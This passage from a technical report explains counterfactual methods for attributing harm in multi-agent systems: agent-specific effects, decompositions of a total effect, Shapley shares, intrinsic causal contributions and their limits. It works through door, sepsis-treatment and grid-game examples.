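Miles thinks the effects can still be useful, because they compare two policies that someone could adopt. He illustrates this with data on HIV patients in Nigeria, where the question was whether one drug combination led to more treatment failures than another because patients took it less regularly. An earlier analysis estimated the effect at 0.0014, which was not statistically significant. If that estimate were exact, patients on the first combination would have a risk of failure 0.14 percentage points higher if they took their pills as regularly as people on that combination typically do than if they took them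 as regularly as people on the other one do. Miles says that, without further assumptions, even this would not be evidence that the drugs affected any patient through adherence.

### Playing recorded responses back

The strongest reply to the whole objection is available only when the agents and their environment are software. An engineer can then return a subject to its earlier state by saving a copy of the simulation just before the action and restoring it as often as necessary. The engineer restores the copy, runs it with the door closed and the same random seeds as the recorded run, and records what the visitor agent does. Then the engineer restores the copy again, leaves the door open, and overrides the visitor agent's choice with the choice it made with the door closed. The engineer can now observe the final loss, which is Y(a*, Z(a)).

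This procedure needs no assumption of cross-world independence. In the tip example, the simulator's saved state includes the tip and the valuables, so across many nights the engineer finds a theft rate of 10%. In the guard example, the effect through the visitor is zero on every night. With several agents and many steps, the engineer can restore and override in the same way to produce the three runs that define an agent-specific effect. Anyone with the same code and seeds can reproduce the result.

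Two practical conditions limit this. First, each random draw must be tied to a particular event. If all the agents draw random numbers from one sequence and the visitor draws one more when the door is closed, every later number goes to the wrong event, and even the weather may change. Giving each agent a separate sequence for each step solves this in a simulated building, but it's harder for language-model agents once their conversations have diverged, as Shah noted. Second, everything that reacts must be inside the simulator, because an engineer can't reset a real clinician.

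Even when the procedure runs perfectly, its result depends on the rule the program uses to turn a seed into an action, and many rules fit the same policy. The two equations for the less predictable visitor are two such rules, and they gave −6.86 and −8 for the night of the theft.

Both rules give an average of −4.8, but averages can depend on the rule too. Suppose the guard is awake on half of all nights, whether the door is open or closed. As before, an awake guard locks the valuables away and keeps the visitor out. The engineer wants the average agent-specific effect that closing the door has through the visitor alone, so the mixed run keeps the guard's behaviour from the open-door run.

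| How the guard's seed works | Average effect through the visitor |
|---|---|
| The same seeds wake the guard in both runs | 0 |
| The guard's draws in the two runs are unrelated | −2 |
| Seeds that wake the guard in one run don't in the other | −4 |

All three rules produce the same frequency of each behavior by the guard and the visitor, whether the door is open or closed. Robins and Richardson describe the same problem for a variable that the treatment affects and that influences both the mediator and the outcome. One formula for the direct effect follows if the value this variable would take with treatment is independent of the value it would take without treatment, and a different formula follows if one value determines the other. They see no empirical basis for preferring either assumption and advise against adopting one merely to get an answer.

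If the question is what a particular program would have done with a particular seed, the engineer should use that program's actual rule. The rule is a less convincing basis for measuring how much of a harm came about through the visitor, because a programmer could change the answer from −6.86 to −8 by reordering a list of options, without changing the probability of any of the visitor's actions. An analyst therefore has to defend a rule or report results for several.

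An engineer who needs only an average can avoid the choice by using the software version of the screen. The visitor agent receives an edited observation in which the open door looks closed, and every run uses fresh random draws. The average over many runs is −4.8 under either of the visitor's rules. This average doesn't give the value for the night of the theft.

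## Does the total split into an agents' part and an environment's part?

For closing the door, the frozen effect of −9 and the effect through the visitor of −8 add up to −17, so they can't be the two parts of a total effect of −10. In their ICML 2025 follow-up paper, Triantafyllou and colleagues give a formula that does divide the total exactly. It keeps the −8 as the agents' part and measures the environment's part differently.

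### Adding and subtracting one run

The agents' part is the total agent-specific effect, which comes from the mixed run where every agent is an effect agent. In that run, the action stays at a*, and all agents later act as they would have under a.

For the environment's part, the analyst compares the same mixed run with the alternative run, in which the action is a and everybody responds to it:

reverse state-specific effect = E[Y under a*, with every later action as under a, given the trajectory] − E[Y under a, given the trajectory]

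The agents do the same things in both terms, so any difference comes from the action's influence on the states. The comparison is "reverse" because it goes from a back to a*, whereas the ordinary state-specific effect goes from a* to a and keeps the recorded actions. The theorem is:

total counterfactual effect = total agent-specific effect − reverse state-specific effect

To prove it, write M for the expected outcome of the mixed run, then add and subtract M:

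total = E[Y under a] − Y as recorded = (M − Y as recorded) − (M − E[Y under a])

The bracket on the left is the total agent-specific effect, and the one on the right is the reverse state-specific effect.

In the door case, M is 2, the loss when the door is open and the visitor walks on. The total agent-specific effect is 2 − 10 = −8 and the reverse state-specific effect is 2 − 0 = +2, so the total effect is −8 − 2 = −10. The +2 is the water damage that would come back if the door were open and the visitor still walked on. Subtracting it contributes −2 to the total, which is the damage that the closed door prevents by itself.

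The proof uses only the definitions, so the formula holds in every model and no experiment could contradict it. For the same reason, the formula can't show that M was the right run to add and subtract.

Pearl had proved the same relationship for direct and indirect effects in general:

total effect = natural indirect effect − natural direct effect of the reverse change

Triantafyllou and colleagues present their theorem as an extension of Pearl's. If the mediator is the list of all later actions by all agents, the total agent-specific effect is Pearl's natural indirect effect and the two formulas coincide. They add this choice of mediator, which puts everything the agents do in one part of the total effect and every state transition in the other.

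Pearl calls these relationships strange but shows that they reduce to ordinary addition in linear models. In those models, reversing a change flips the sign of its effect and keeps the size the same, so subtracting the reverse effect is the same as adding the forward one. In the door case, however, the forward effect through the building is −9 and the reverse effect is +2.

### The same total in the other order

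The analyst could also have added and subtracted the other mixed run, with the door closed and the visitor's recorded action. Write F for its expected outcome, which is 1:

total = (F − Y as recorded) − (F − E[Y under a])

The left bracket is now the ordinary state-specific effect, 1 − 10 = −9. The right bracket is a reverse total agent-specific effect, the change if the agents went back to their recorded actions while the door stayed closed, which is 1 − 0 = +1. Their difference is again −9 − 1 = −10. Pearl states both versions of his formula, but Triantafyllou and colleagues state only the one with M. The mirror version for trajectories and the shares below are arithmetic and aren't in their paper.

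| Order of the changes | Visitor's part | Building's part | Visitor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents first (uses M) | −8 | −2 | 80% |
| Environment first (uses F) | −1 | −9 | 10% |
| Average of the two | −4.5 | −5.5 | 45% |

The shares differ because either change alone prevents the theft, so preventing it counts toward the share of whichever change the analyst makes first. If the visitor's behaviour changes first, that prevents the theft, and closing the door prevents only the water. If the door closes first, that prevents the theft, and the visitor's response prevents only the damage to the lock.

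The overlap between the two is the interaction, and here it is +7:

−8 (visitor) − 9 (building) + 7 (interaction) = −10

It is 7, not 8, because frightening the visitor off saves the 8 lost to theft when the door is open, and still saves 1 when it is closed.

*Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (Plečko, 2024) uses a three-term formula of this kind, taken from the statistician Tyler VanderWeele. Plečko reports that critics often count the reverse change in Pearl's formula as a shortcoming, and he traces the problem to interaction. When the interaction is a separate term, both effects are measured in the same direction from the same starting point. The printed formula has the wrong sign on its third term, which would make that term −7 in the door case and the total −24. Plečko also proposes testing whether the interaction differs significantly from zero and using a simpler split if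 it doesn't.

Some authors use "pure" and "total" for the same distinction. According to *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024), a pure effect excludes the interaction and a total effect includes it. The agents-first order combines a pure effect through the visitor (−8) with a total effect through the building (−9 + 7 = −2), while the other order combines a total effect through the visitor with a pure effect through the building.

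The two orders agree whenever the interaction is zero. With one mediator, an interaction requires that the action change what the mediator does and that the mediator's effect on the outcome depend on the action (Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, 2014, *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*). The first condition fails if the visitor ignores the door, and the second fails if intruders do the same damage whether the door is open or closed.

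With the less predictable visitor, both requirements still hold on average over many nights. The average total effect of −7.5 splits into −4.8 through the visitor and −2.7 through the building, or into −0.6 through the visitor and −6.9 through the building. The interaction is 7 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 4.2, because closing the door lowers the visitor's rate of going in from 0.7 to 0.1.

In the most extreme case, an order gives one side the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example by Pearl and Dana Mackenzie in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the proteins do anything alone, so the natural direct and natural indirect effects are both zero, although the drug works. Depending on the order, the route through the proteins gets either all of the credit for the cure or none of it.

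### Is either order privileged?

Daniel and colleagues call the choice of order "somewhat arbitrary" in many contexts, since it only assigns the interaction to one side or the other. Someone analyzing a recorded harm might still have reasons to prefer one order.

One reason could be that effects should be measured from the recorded night. Daniel and colleagues argue similarly that effects in medical trials are easiest to interpret when measured against the standard treatment. But this argument supports the −8 and the −9 equally, and the two don't sum to the total. It is a better reason to measure the part of greatest interest from the record and include the interaction in the other part. Triantafyllou and colleagues want to know about the agents, so this favours their order. An engineer who mainly wants to know about the building could use the same argument for the other order.

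With only one response, the order of events seems to support counting the environment's part first, since the door is closed before the visitor arrives. Over many steps, states and actions alternate, so putting every state transition before every action would no longer follow the order of events.

The two orders also require different losses, each from a combination that this visitor's rule excludes. The agents-first order uses the loss when the visitor walks past an open door (2), and the environment-first order uses the loss when the visitor tries a closed one (1). If the damage to the lock had cost 6 instead, the agents-first split would still be −8 for the visitor and −2 for the building, but the environment-first split would be −6 and −4. The owner can probably estimate the water damage from rainy nights when the door was open and nobody came by. Damage from someone trying to get through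 a closed door may be harder to estimate, which is a modest reason to use the agents-first order here. In other cases, the mixed run used by the environment-first order may be easier to check.

An analyst who doesn't want to choose can average the two orders, which gives −4.5 and −5.5. Daniel and colleagues show that, with one mediator, a particular randomised experiment would measure these averaged effects. In the door example, suppose a coin flip decides whether the doorway is physically open, and the experimenter changes only the visitor's behaviour from going in to walking on. The loss then changes by −8 or −1 with equal probability, or −4.5 on average.

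Averaged effects also add up without any reversal, because reversing the change of action only flips their sign. *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) proves a related result for actions with several ordered levels, such as doses. It sums effects of this kind over each step from one level to the next.

The average becomes harder to interpret with more mediators. With two mediators, one of which affects the other, Daniel and colleagues count four paths and 24 ways to split the total among them, and they know of no similar experiment that corresponds to the average. With three mediators there are eight paths and, by the same count, 40,320 splits. Triantafyllou and colleagues reduce the choice to two splits by grouping all the actions together and all the states together.

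Researchers in other fields also have to choose between parts that add up and parts that share a baseline. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes two common conventions. A sequential decomposition switches off the paths in a fixed order, and its parts add up to the total. A reference-zero decomposition measures each path against the same baseline, which makes the effects easier to interpret.

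None of these arguments shows that 80% of the caretaker's effect actually went through the visitor. The agents-first order is a reasonable default for asking how the agents' responses would have changed the recorded harm. But the percentage means little unless the interaction is reported with it, and when the interaction is as large as it is here, the three terms −8, −9 and +7 are more informative than either split.

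### A treatment at step 10

Triantafyllou and colleagues first apply their formula to the failed sepsis treatment, for which they estimated a total effect of 0.82 from giving vasopressors instead of ventilation at step 10. The agents' part of this effect is 0.374 (45.6%), and the part through the patient's state is 0.446 (54.4%).

Suppose the patient still gets ventilation at step 10, but from then on the clinician and the AI act as they would have if the patient had received vasopressors. The chance of success is then 37.4%. Changing the treatment at step 10 as well raises it to 82%.

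Splitting the total in the other order requires the chance of success if the patient had received vasopressors at step 10 and both agents had then repeated their recorded actions. The three figures above don't determine that chance, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The agents' part would be 0.82 minus that chance, so it could be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.82. The 45.6% is therefore correct for the order that Triantafyllou and colleagues chose, but it is weak evidence that the agents' responses and the patient's condition mattered about equally.

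Triantafyllou and colleagues then divide the agents' part between the two agents. The AI's later recommendations account for about 26.5% of the total effect and the clinician's own later decisions for about 19.1%. They suggest using such shares to apportion blame, which requires further assumptions. They also use a different method to divide the environment's part among the patient's states.

### Objects and routes in the grid game

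The interaction can be strong, as in the grid game with a language-model planner and two trained actors. The planner, a Llama 2 model, reads text reports on what the boxes contain and who is carrying what. In the recorded run, with pink objects for both actors, the team's total reward is 183.2.

When Triantafyllou and colleagues make one actor pick up a green object instead of a pink one, it takes a route with green cells to the green delivery point. Delivering a pink object earns 180 and a green one 150. The penalty for crossing a green cell is 40 on average, or 10 for an actor carrying a green object. The penalty for a pink cell is 30, 50 or 70, or 5, 15 or 25 for an actor carrying a pink object. The actor crosses four coloured cells on either route, and in the recorded run the penalty was 25 at each.

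To compute the mixed runs, Triantafyllou and colleagues keep the moves and change the penalties to those for the other object. The same noise that gave the worst reduced penalty on a pink cell, 25, gives the worst full one, 70. From the paper's reward table, the expected team rewards work out as follows:

| | Moves of the recorded run (pink route) | Moves after picking up green (green route) |
|---|---|---|
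| Actor carries pink | 183.2 | 94.0 |
| Actor carries green | 3.2 | 214.0 |

These sums don't discount later rewards, as Triantafyllou and colleagues do, and only the penalties in them depend on the object. The game's rules imply that an object delivered to the wrong point earns nothing, which would make the two mismatched cells even lower.

The total effect is 214.0 − 183.2 = +30.8. If the agents' part is taken first, it is −89.2 and the environment's part is +120. If the environment's part is taken first, it is −180 and the agents' part is +210.8. Adding the two forward effects, −89.2 and −180, gives −269.2, even though the change improves the outcome.

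An actor does well when its route matches its object. Changing only the route or only the object spoils the match and does harm, but changing both does good. In this case, even the sign of each part depends on the order of the changes, and the agents' share of the total would be −290% in one order and 684% in the other. Triantafyllou and colleagues report that in their experiment the forward effects don't add up to the total and that their formula holds. The first result is informative, but the second only confirms that the calculation is correct, since the formula always holds.

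The planner's share of the agents' part is still zero. Its instruction alone doesn't move anything on the grid, and adding the planner to a group that already includes the actors makes no difference, because the actors' moves already come from the alternative run, where they received the new instruction.

When Triantafyllou and colleagues change the planner's instruction instead, the total effect is the same, but all of it runs through the agents. If every later action stays as recorded, the actor picks up the pink object whatever the planner said, so the state-specific effect is zero. If every later action is set to what it would be after the new instruction, restoring the old instruction changes nothing, so the reverse state-specific effect is also zero. The interaction is therefore zero, and splitting the total in either order gives the same answer.

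The split depends on which action the analyst changes. If the analyst changes the pickup, its effect on later penalties belongs to the environment. If the analyst changes the instruction, the pickup counts as a later response by an agent, so all of its effects belong to the agents. Changing the instruction instead of the pickup therefore moves the agents' part from −89.2 to +30.8, although the actor ends up with the same object on the same route. In a model like this, an agent that only sends messages always has an environment's part of zero, however much harm its messages cause.

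### Sharing the agents' part

When several agents respond, their separate agent-specific effects need not add up to the total agent-specific effect. Suppose two visitors pass the open door, each able to steal everything alone, and both would walk on if it were closed. The effect through either visitor alone is 0, because the other still steals everything, but the effect through both is −8. If the theft instead needs two people, the effect through each visitor is −8, because either one walking on prevents it. The separate effects then add up to −16, while the effect through both is still −8.

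Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the total with the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. Imagine the agents joining the group of effect agents one at a time. Each time, the analyst notes how much the newcomer changes the group's agent-specific effect, and an agent's share is the average of these amounts over all possible orders of joining. For two agents, A and B, the formula is:

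share of A = ½ × (effect through A alone) + ½ × (effect through both − effect through B alone)

If either visitor could steal everything alone, A's share is ½ × 0 + ½ × (−8 − 0) = −4. If stealing takes both of them, A's share is ½ × (−8) + ½ × (−8 + 8) = −4 again. The shares add up to −8 in both cases.

The method has four properties, which Triantafyllou and colleagues treat as axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total agent-specific effect.
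- Invariance: an agent that adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amounts to every group get equal shares.
- Contribution monotonicity: an agent's share depends only on what it adds to each group, and it can't fall if those amounts rise or stay the same.

The economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only rule with all four properties. This is a good reason to use it if one accepts the axioms, but in the example of the two visitors, each gets −4 whether one visitor staying away would have prevented the theft or made no difference. Reporting the separate effects as well would distinguish these cases. According to the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), Shah's replay method for language-model agents uses Shapley values for a related purpose, to detect redundancy and synergy among the events in a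 run.

It is also odd that Triantafyllou and colleagues average over all orders when they share the effect among agents, but use a single order in the preceding step, which separates the agents from the environment. Applying the Shapley value to the visitor and the building as two players would give the −4.5 and −5.5 from earlier.

Calculating the shares exactly requires an agent-specific effect for every possible group of agents, and the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of agents. There are 3 groups for two agents, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Triantafyllou and colleagues point to a sampling method that needs far fewer evaluations, on the order of n(log n)² for n agents, and still produces shares that add up to the total.

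Language models make each sample slower to compute, and in the grid game the planner took more than 90% of the time needed to sample one alternative run. But the analyst has to query the agents only in the alternative run, because in the mixed runs all later actions are already known and only the environment has to run again. The exponential growth is therefore in simulator runs, which may take little compute, and not in language model queries.

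### How far the separate effects miss

To test the sharing rule, Triantafyllou and colleagues computed the effects through the clinician, through the AI and through both for each of the 8,728 actions from their second sepsis experiment. The Shapley shares always added up to the total agent-specific effect, but the separate effects through the clinician and the AI did not, and the discrepancy was as large as 95%.

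The 95% gap is the largest, not a typical one, so it shows that adding separate effects can go badly wrong but not how often it does. Some gap is expected in this setting because a new recommendation from the AI matters only if the clinician doesn't override it, so the effect through one agent depends on what the other does. The efficiency property guarantees that the shares always add up, so the fact that they do is not evidence that either agent's share is right.

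The results for different levels of trust are better evidence. The Shapley shares kept the pattern that made the original agent-specific effect plausible, and at full trust the AI's share made up all of the agents' part. The estimates varied little across ten runs with different random seeds.

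## Which state transitions carry the environment's part?

The Shapley value divides the agents' part of an effect among the agents, but the environment's part can also run through many steps. For the failed sepsis treatment, 0.446 of the total effect of 0.82 came through the patient's state, which changed repeatedly between step 10 and the end of the treatment. To divide that figure among the states, Triantafyllou and colleagues adapt the intrinsic causal contribution, a measure from *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2024).

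### What each train adds to the delay

PyWhy's *Quantifying Intrinsic Causal Influence*, a documentation page for a causal-inference software library, explains the measure with an example from Janzing and colleagues. Train C can't leave until train B arrives, and train B can't leave until train A arrives. Suppose A often runs very late, while B and C rarely add much delay. Holding B to its timetable would remove most of C's delay, but B's intrinsic contribution is small because it counts only the delay that B adds, and nearly all of B's delay comes from A.

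To isolate that delay, Janzing and colleagues rewrite each variable in terms of noise alone. If every delay passes on in full, the equations are:

delay of A = noise of A

delay of B = noise of A + noise of B

delay of C = noise of A + noise of B + noise of C

In any structural causal model, an analyst can keep substituting one equation into the next until only noise terms remain. The intrinsic contribution of a variable X to a target Y is the drop in uncertainty about Y from learning X's own noise:

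intrinsic contribution of X = uncertainty(Y) − uncertainty(Y, given X's noise)

Uncertainty can mean variance or entropy, another measure of how unpredictable a variable is. An analyst who already knows some other noise terms computes both quantities given those terms.

Suppose A, B and C each add an independent delay, with standard deviations of 10, 2 and 2 minutes. The variances are 100, 4 and 4, so A accounts for about 93% of the variance in C's total delay, and B for less than 4%. In the earlier chain of command, the relay that passes on every order would account for none of the variance, because it has no noise of its own.

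The measure has to use uncertainty because learning a noise term doesn't change the average prediction of Y. It raises the prediction in some cases and lowers it in others, and these changes cancel out. This matters for the environment's part of an effect, which is an average.

### An experiment that leaves the timetable as it was

Noise terms are unobserved, so it isn't obvious that "learning" one has a causal meaning. Janzing and colleagues address this with structure-preserving interventions. These randomise a variable but, unlike ordinary interventions, keep its usual dependence on its causes, so the joint distribution of all the observed variables stays the same.

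In the train example, a dispatcher could wait to see when A arrives, draw an extra delay from B's usual distribution, and run B accordingly. Over many days, the records would look the same as before. But because the dispatcher drew the extra delay, they know how much B added each day and can measure how much this explains about C. They need B's equation to combine the draw with A's arrival.

*On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan et al., 2022) proposes a measure that combines ordinary interventions with the Shapley value. On a day when A is 10 minutes late and the other trains add no delay, setting A's delay to 10 makes C 10 minutes late. So does setting B's delay to 10, or setting both. If C is normally punctual, the Shapley value gives A and B 5 minutes each. B gets half the credit for a delay it only passed on, but the credit is in minutes, whereas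 an intrinsic contribution is a drop in variance.

### The order in which the analyst learns the noise

How much a noise term explains can depend on what the analyst already knows. Suppose the caretaker leaves the door open on half of all nights and the less predictable visitor follows the equation with the cut-offs at 0.7 and 0.1. The owner's loss varies from night to night, with a variance of about 20.8. The caretaker's and the visitor's noise explain these shares of it:

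| Noise learned first | Caretaker's share | Visitor's share |
|---|---|---|
| Caretaker's | 68% | 32% |
| Visitor's | 83% | 17% |
| Average of the two orders | 75% | 25% |

The visitor's noise matters mostly when the door is open, so an analyst learns more from it if they already know the state of the door. The same interaction made the total effect split differently depending on which change came first.

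In many causal graphs, there is no reason to prefer one order over another, so Janzing and colleagues average over all orders with the Shapley value, which gives the 75% and 25% here. For linear models, such as the one in the train example, the order makes no difference, and they show that their measure reduces to a simple analysis of variance.

*On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) applies intrinsic contributions to neural networks and relates them to Sobol' indices, which divide the variance of a model's output among its inputs. In the door case, the visitor's 17% is the first-order Sobol' index, the share of variance an input explains alone. The 32% is the total index, which also includes what the input explains jointly with other inputs. Both indices measure how much the outcome would vary, not how large it is on average.

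### From the trains to a trajectory

In the method of Triantafyllou and colleagues, the target is a gap between two counterfactual outcomes:

gap = Y under a*, with every later action as under a − Y under a

The average of this gap, given the trajectory, is the reverse state-specific effect. Triantafyllou and colleagues use variance as the measure of uncertainty, and they consider only noise values that fit the trajectory. The analyst learns the noise one step at a time, in the order in which the steps happen:

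contribution of step k = E[Var(gap, given the trajectory and the noise before step k)] − E[Var(gap, given the trajectory and the noise up to and including step k)]

score of step k = contribution of step k ÷ Var(gap, given the trajectory) × reverse state-specific effect

If the gap has no variance, every score is 0. Triantafyllou and colleagues don't average over orders, because the states already have a single order in time. This removes an arbitrary choice, but the order still affects the result. When two steps interact, the later one gets credit for whatever they explain only jointly, as the visitor did with 32%.

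They prove that the scores add up to the reverse state-specific effect whenever the gap has some variance. Each step starts with the variance that remains after the previous one, so the intermediate terms cancel. All of the variance remains just before the first state the action can affect, because both runs keep everything earlier as recorded. None remains at the end, because the gap is fixed once every noise term is known. The contributions therefore add up to the whole variance, and the shares to 100%.

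To estimate the variance that remains at a given step, the analyst draws the noise up to that step and holds it fixed, then draws the later noise many times, computes the gap each time and takes the variance. The analyst repeats this with fresh draws of the earlier noise and averages the results. The number of estimates grows in proportion to the number of steps, so for long trajectories Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest scoring blocks of consecutive steps. If a single step dominates, a binary search can find it, because the remaining variance never rises as more of the noise is fixed.

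A step's noise includes the noise in the agents' actions at that step as well as the noise behind the state itself. A step's score can therefore come from an agent's unpredictability, even though the total being divided is the environment's part. For example, there is a 1/7 chance that the less predictable visitor on the night of the theft would also have tried a closed door. If so, the gap between the open and the closed door is 10 − 1 = 9, and otherwise it is 2 − 0 = 2. The gap has a mean of 3 and a variance of 6, and all of the variance comes from the visitor's choice. The step at which the visitor decides therefore scores 3, and the transition that produces the loss scores 0.

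Under the other equation for the same visitor, someone who went through the open door would certainly have left a closed one alone. The gap is then certainly 2, and the method divides nothing. The choice of equation therefore determines whether there are any scores.

### Four green cells

When an actor in the grid game picks up the green object, the environment's part of the effect is +120 before discounting. All of it comes from the four green cells on the actor's new route, where the possible penalties are 5, 10 or 15 with a green object and 30, 40 or 50 with a pink one. A given noise value produces the lowest, middle or highest penalty with either object, so the penalties at each cell differ by 25, 30 or 35.

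The cells differ only in how likely each penalty is. The reward table gives the probabilities, and the other figures follow from them:

| Green cell | Chances of a gap of 25, 30 and 35 | Average gap | Variance | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column 4 | 30%, 40%, 30% | 30 | 15 | 33% | 40 |
| Column 5 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 30 | 12.5 | 28% | 33.3 |
| Column 6 | 20%, 60%, 20% | 30 | 10 | 22% | 26.7 |
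| Column 7 | 15%, 70%, 15% | 30 | 7.5 | 17% | 20 |

Each cell accounts for a quarter of the +120, but the cell in column 4 gets twice the score of the cell in column 7 because the penalty in column 4 is harder to predict.

These shares are calculated from the reward table, and Triantafyllou and colleagues don't report them as numbers. They do report that only the four states at which the actor crosses the coloured cells have non-zero scores, which is consistent with the shares. They also say that the scores fall over time because the penalties at the earlier cells are more uncertain, which is harder to reconcile with their table. The actor moves left, so if the columns are numbered from the left, it reaches column 7 first and the shares should rise from 17% to 33%. Discounting can't explain the difference, since the 1% discount per step used to train the actors changes each share by less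 than one percentage point. The columns may be numbered from the right, or the table or the text may contain an error.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also computed the true scores directly, and they fell within the standard errors of the estimates. This is good evidence that the sampling procedure works, but it doesn't show that variance is the right basis for dividing the effect.

### A certain effect scores nothing

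The difference between averages and variances was modest in the grid game, but it can be extreme. Suppose that leaving a door open adds exactly 5 to the owner's loss through water damage. At the next step, a draught either adds 1 or saves 1, with equal probability. The total added loss is then 6 or 4, with a mean of 5 and a variance of 1. All the variance comes from the draught, so the draught scores 5 and the water scores 0, even though the draught makes no difference on average.

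The result would be the same if the draught added or saved only a thousandth of a unit, because it would still account for all the variance. If the draught did nothing, the gap would have no variance and both steps would score 0. A negligible amount of randomness at one step can therefore cause the whole effect to be attributed to that step.

Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that the method never divides anything when there is no randomness in the environment or the policies. In the original door case, the visitor is predictable and the record shows that it rained, so the gap of 2 is certain and every score is 0. The theorem doesn't apply because it requires some variance.

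The grid game would have a similar problem if the delivery reward depended on the object. In the run where the actor carries a pink object along the green route, it would lose the 150 for delivering a green object, and the environment's part would be 270 instead of 120. The delivery is certain, so it would score 0, and the four cells would share its 150. The score of the cell in column 4 would rise from 40 to 90, although nothing about that cell had changed.

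The scores also can't distinguish transitions that raise the loss from those that lower it. Learning more noise never raises the average remaining variance, so every share is zero or positive. Suppose one transition raises the loss by about 10 and another lowers it by about 8, with equal variances and no interaction. Each gets half of the net effect of about 2, so both score about 1.

For an outcome that is a sum of separate costs, it is simpler to report the average gap at each step, which is 30 for each green cell, 5 for the water and 0 for the draught. This doesn't work for outcomes such as survival, which no single step produces. Jung and colleagues' measure can divide an average for such outcomes, but each state in a trajectory depends on the one before it, so states, like train B, would get credit for differences they only passed on.

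### What a score says about a state

Triantafyllou and colleagues interpret a state's score as how much more precisely an analyst could estimate the reverse state-specific effect by also knowing what that state would have been. In the sepsis example, the score is concentrated at step 13, three steps after the changed treatment. They conclude that an analyst who knew the patient's counterfactual state at that step could estimate the effect with almost no uncertainty. Knowing any earlier state would help much less.

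This is a sensible reading. A hospital checking the analysis could concentrate on how patients respond around step 13, where the model's answer is least certain. But that uncertainty doesn't mean that more of the treatment's effect passed through step 13 than through steps 11 and 12.

In one sense, the whole of the environment's part passes through every state. The two runs behind the reverse state-specific effect have the same noise and the same later actions, and the next state depends only on the current state, the joint action and the noise. If the state at any one step were the same in both runs, every later state would be the same too, and the gap between the runs would be zero, provided that the state includes the running total of any rewards.

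The grid game shows how much this differs from what the scores measure. The state just after the pickup, in which the actor holds a green object instead of a pink one, has a score of 0 because it involves no uncertainty. But without that difference in color, none of the penalties on the green cells would have changed.

So the question of which transitions the environment's part of the effect passed through has no informative answer. The scores instead indicate where the uncertainty in the effect arises.

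### The 437 actions

To test the scores, Triantafyllou and colleagues started with the 8,728 alternative actions from their second sepsis experiment. They kept actions taken between 4 and 10 rounds before the end of the recorded treatment. Of those, they kept the ones with a reverse state-specific effect of at least 0.1 in either direction and a variance of at least 0.01. This left 437 actions, or 5%.

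For each action, they computed the score of every later state and then the Gini coefficient of the scores. This coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 if all the states have equal scores and approaches 1 as a single state accounts for the whole total. They found that only a few states had significant scores in most trajectories, whatever their length. They conclude that an analyst needs to infer only a few key states to estimate the effect accurately.

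The finding seems robust within the simulator. The scores, like the agents' shares, varied little with the random seed, and the pattern held under five other versions of the assumed equations.

It is less clear how much we can learn about sepsis from this result. Once a patient has died or gone home, no later step can explain the outcome, so some concentration is likely in any process that ends this way. The Gini coefficient is also not strictly comparable across trajectories of different lengths, because its usual form has a maximum of 0.75 for four states and 0.9 for ten.

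The selection of cases also matters, because the limit on variance removes those in which the environment's part is nearly certain, where dividing it by variance makes least sense. An analyst studying a real case can't exclude it this way. If the environment's part is large and nearly certain, the scores will either be 0 or depend on the little randomness that remains.

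## Can the effects be computed from recorded behaviour?

So far, this report has taken the equations as given. An analyst of a real case starts instead with a log of states and joint actions, and perhaps many logs of similar cases. With enough logs, the analyst can estimate how often each state follows each joint action and how often each agent takes each action. Even if the analyst can also run experiments, the data don't determine an agent-specific effect or, for a single recorded case, even the total effect.

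### Two versions of Tuesday

A small invented version of the ward shows what is missing. On Monday a patient gets treatment C, and the alternative is treatment E. By Tuesday the patient is worse, the same or better, with these probabilities:

| Condition on Tuesday | After C (the treatment given) | After E (the alternative) |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Same | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Better | 0.2 | 0.5 |

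The clinician then sends the patient home if they are better and keeps them in otherwise. A patient who is worse and goes home dies, and everyone else survives. So nobody dies after C and nobody would die after E, which makes the total effect of E on deaths zero.

For the agent-specific effect through the clinician, the patient gets C but the clinician acts on the condition the patient would have had after E. In this mixed run, a patient dies if they would be worse after C and better after E. The table doesn't show how many such patients there are. If everyone who would be worse after C would be better after E, half of all patients die in the mixed run. If none of them would, nobody dies. The average effect through the clinician could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.5. Even a very large randomised trial wouldn't narrow this range, since it would only estimate the table's two columns more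 precisely.

Tuesday's condition affects the outcome both directly and through the clinician's decision. The agent-specific effect uses the condition after C for the direct route and the condition after E for the route through the clinician. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl call a variable in this position a recanting witness, by analogy with a witness who tells two people different stories. They show that data can't determine a path-specific effect that requires one. In their AZT example, the recanting witness is pneumonia, which affects survival directly and through the antibiotics that patients take for it.

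Triantafyllou and colleagues use this criterion to prove that average agent-specific effects are not identifiable when the outcome lies more than one step after the action. An effect is identifiable if the causal graph and the distribution of the data determine it uniquely. The proof starts with an outcome two steps after the action, so the agents act only once in between. The agents who aren't effect agents would then behave as they would under the original action, so holding them to that behaviour changes nothing. The agent-specific effect is therefore an ordinary path-specific effect, and the next state is a recanting witness. If the data don't determine the effect on one state, they also don't determine it on later states that depend on that state. They note that the result holds even with experimental data. It excludes outcomes one step after the action, where the effect is zero because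 no agent has had time to respond.

The theorem covers the door case, where the loss comes two steps after the caretaker's action. Even so, the average effect through the less predictable visitor was −4.8 under both of the visitor's equations. The two equations can agree because the caretaker's action fully determines the state of the door. The ambiguity arises only if the transition is partly random.

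The gap is wider for a recorded case. Suppose the patient had C and was worse on Tuesday. Half of all patients would be worse after C and half would be better after E, but the two groups could be the same people or entirely different people. The chance that this patient would have been better after E could therefore be anything from 0 to 1. The agent-specific effect on this patient's death equals this chance, because the clinician sends home exactly those patients who are better.

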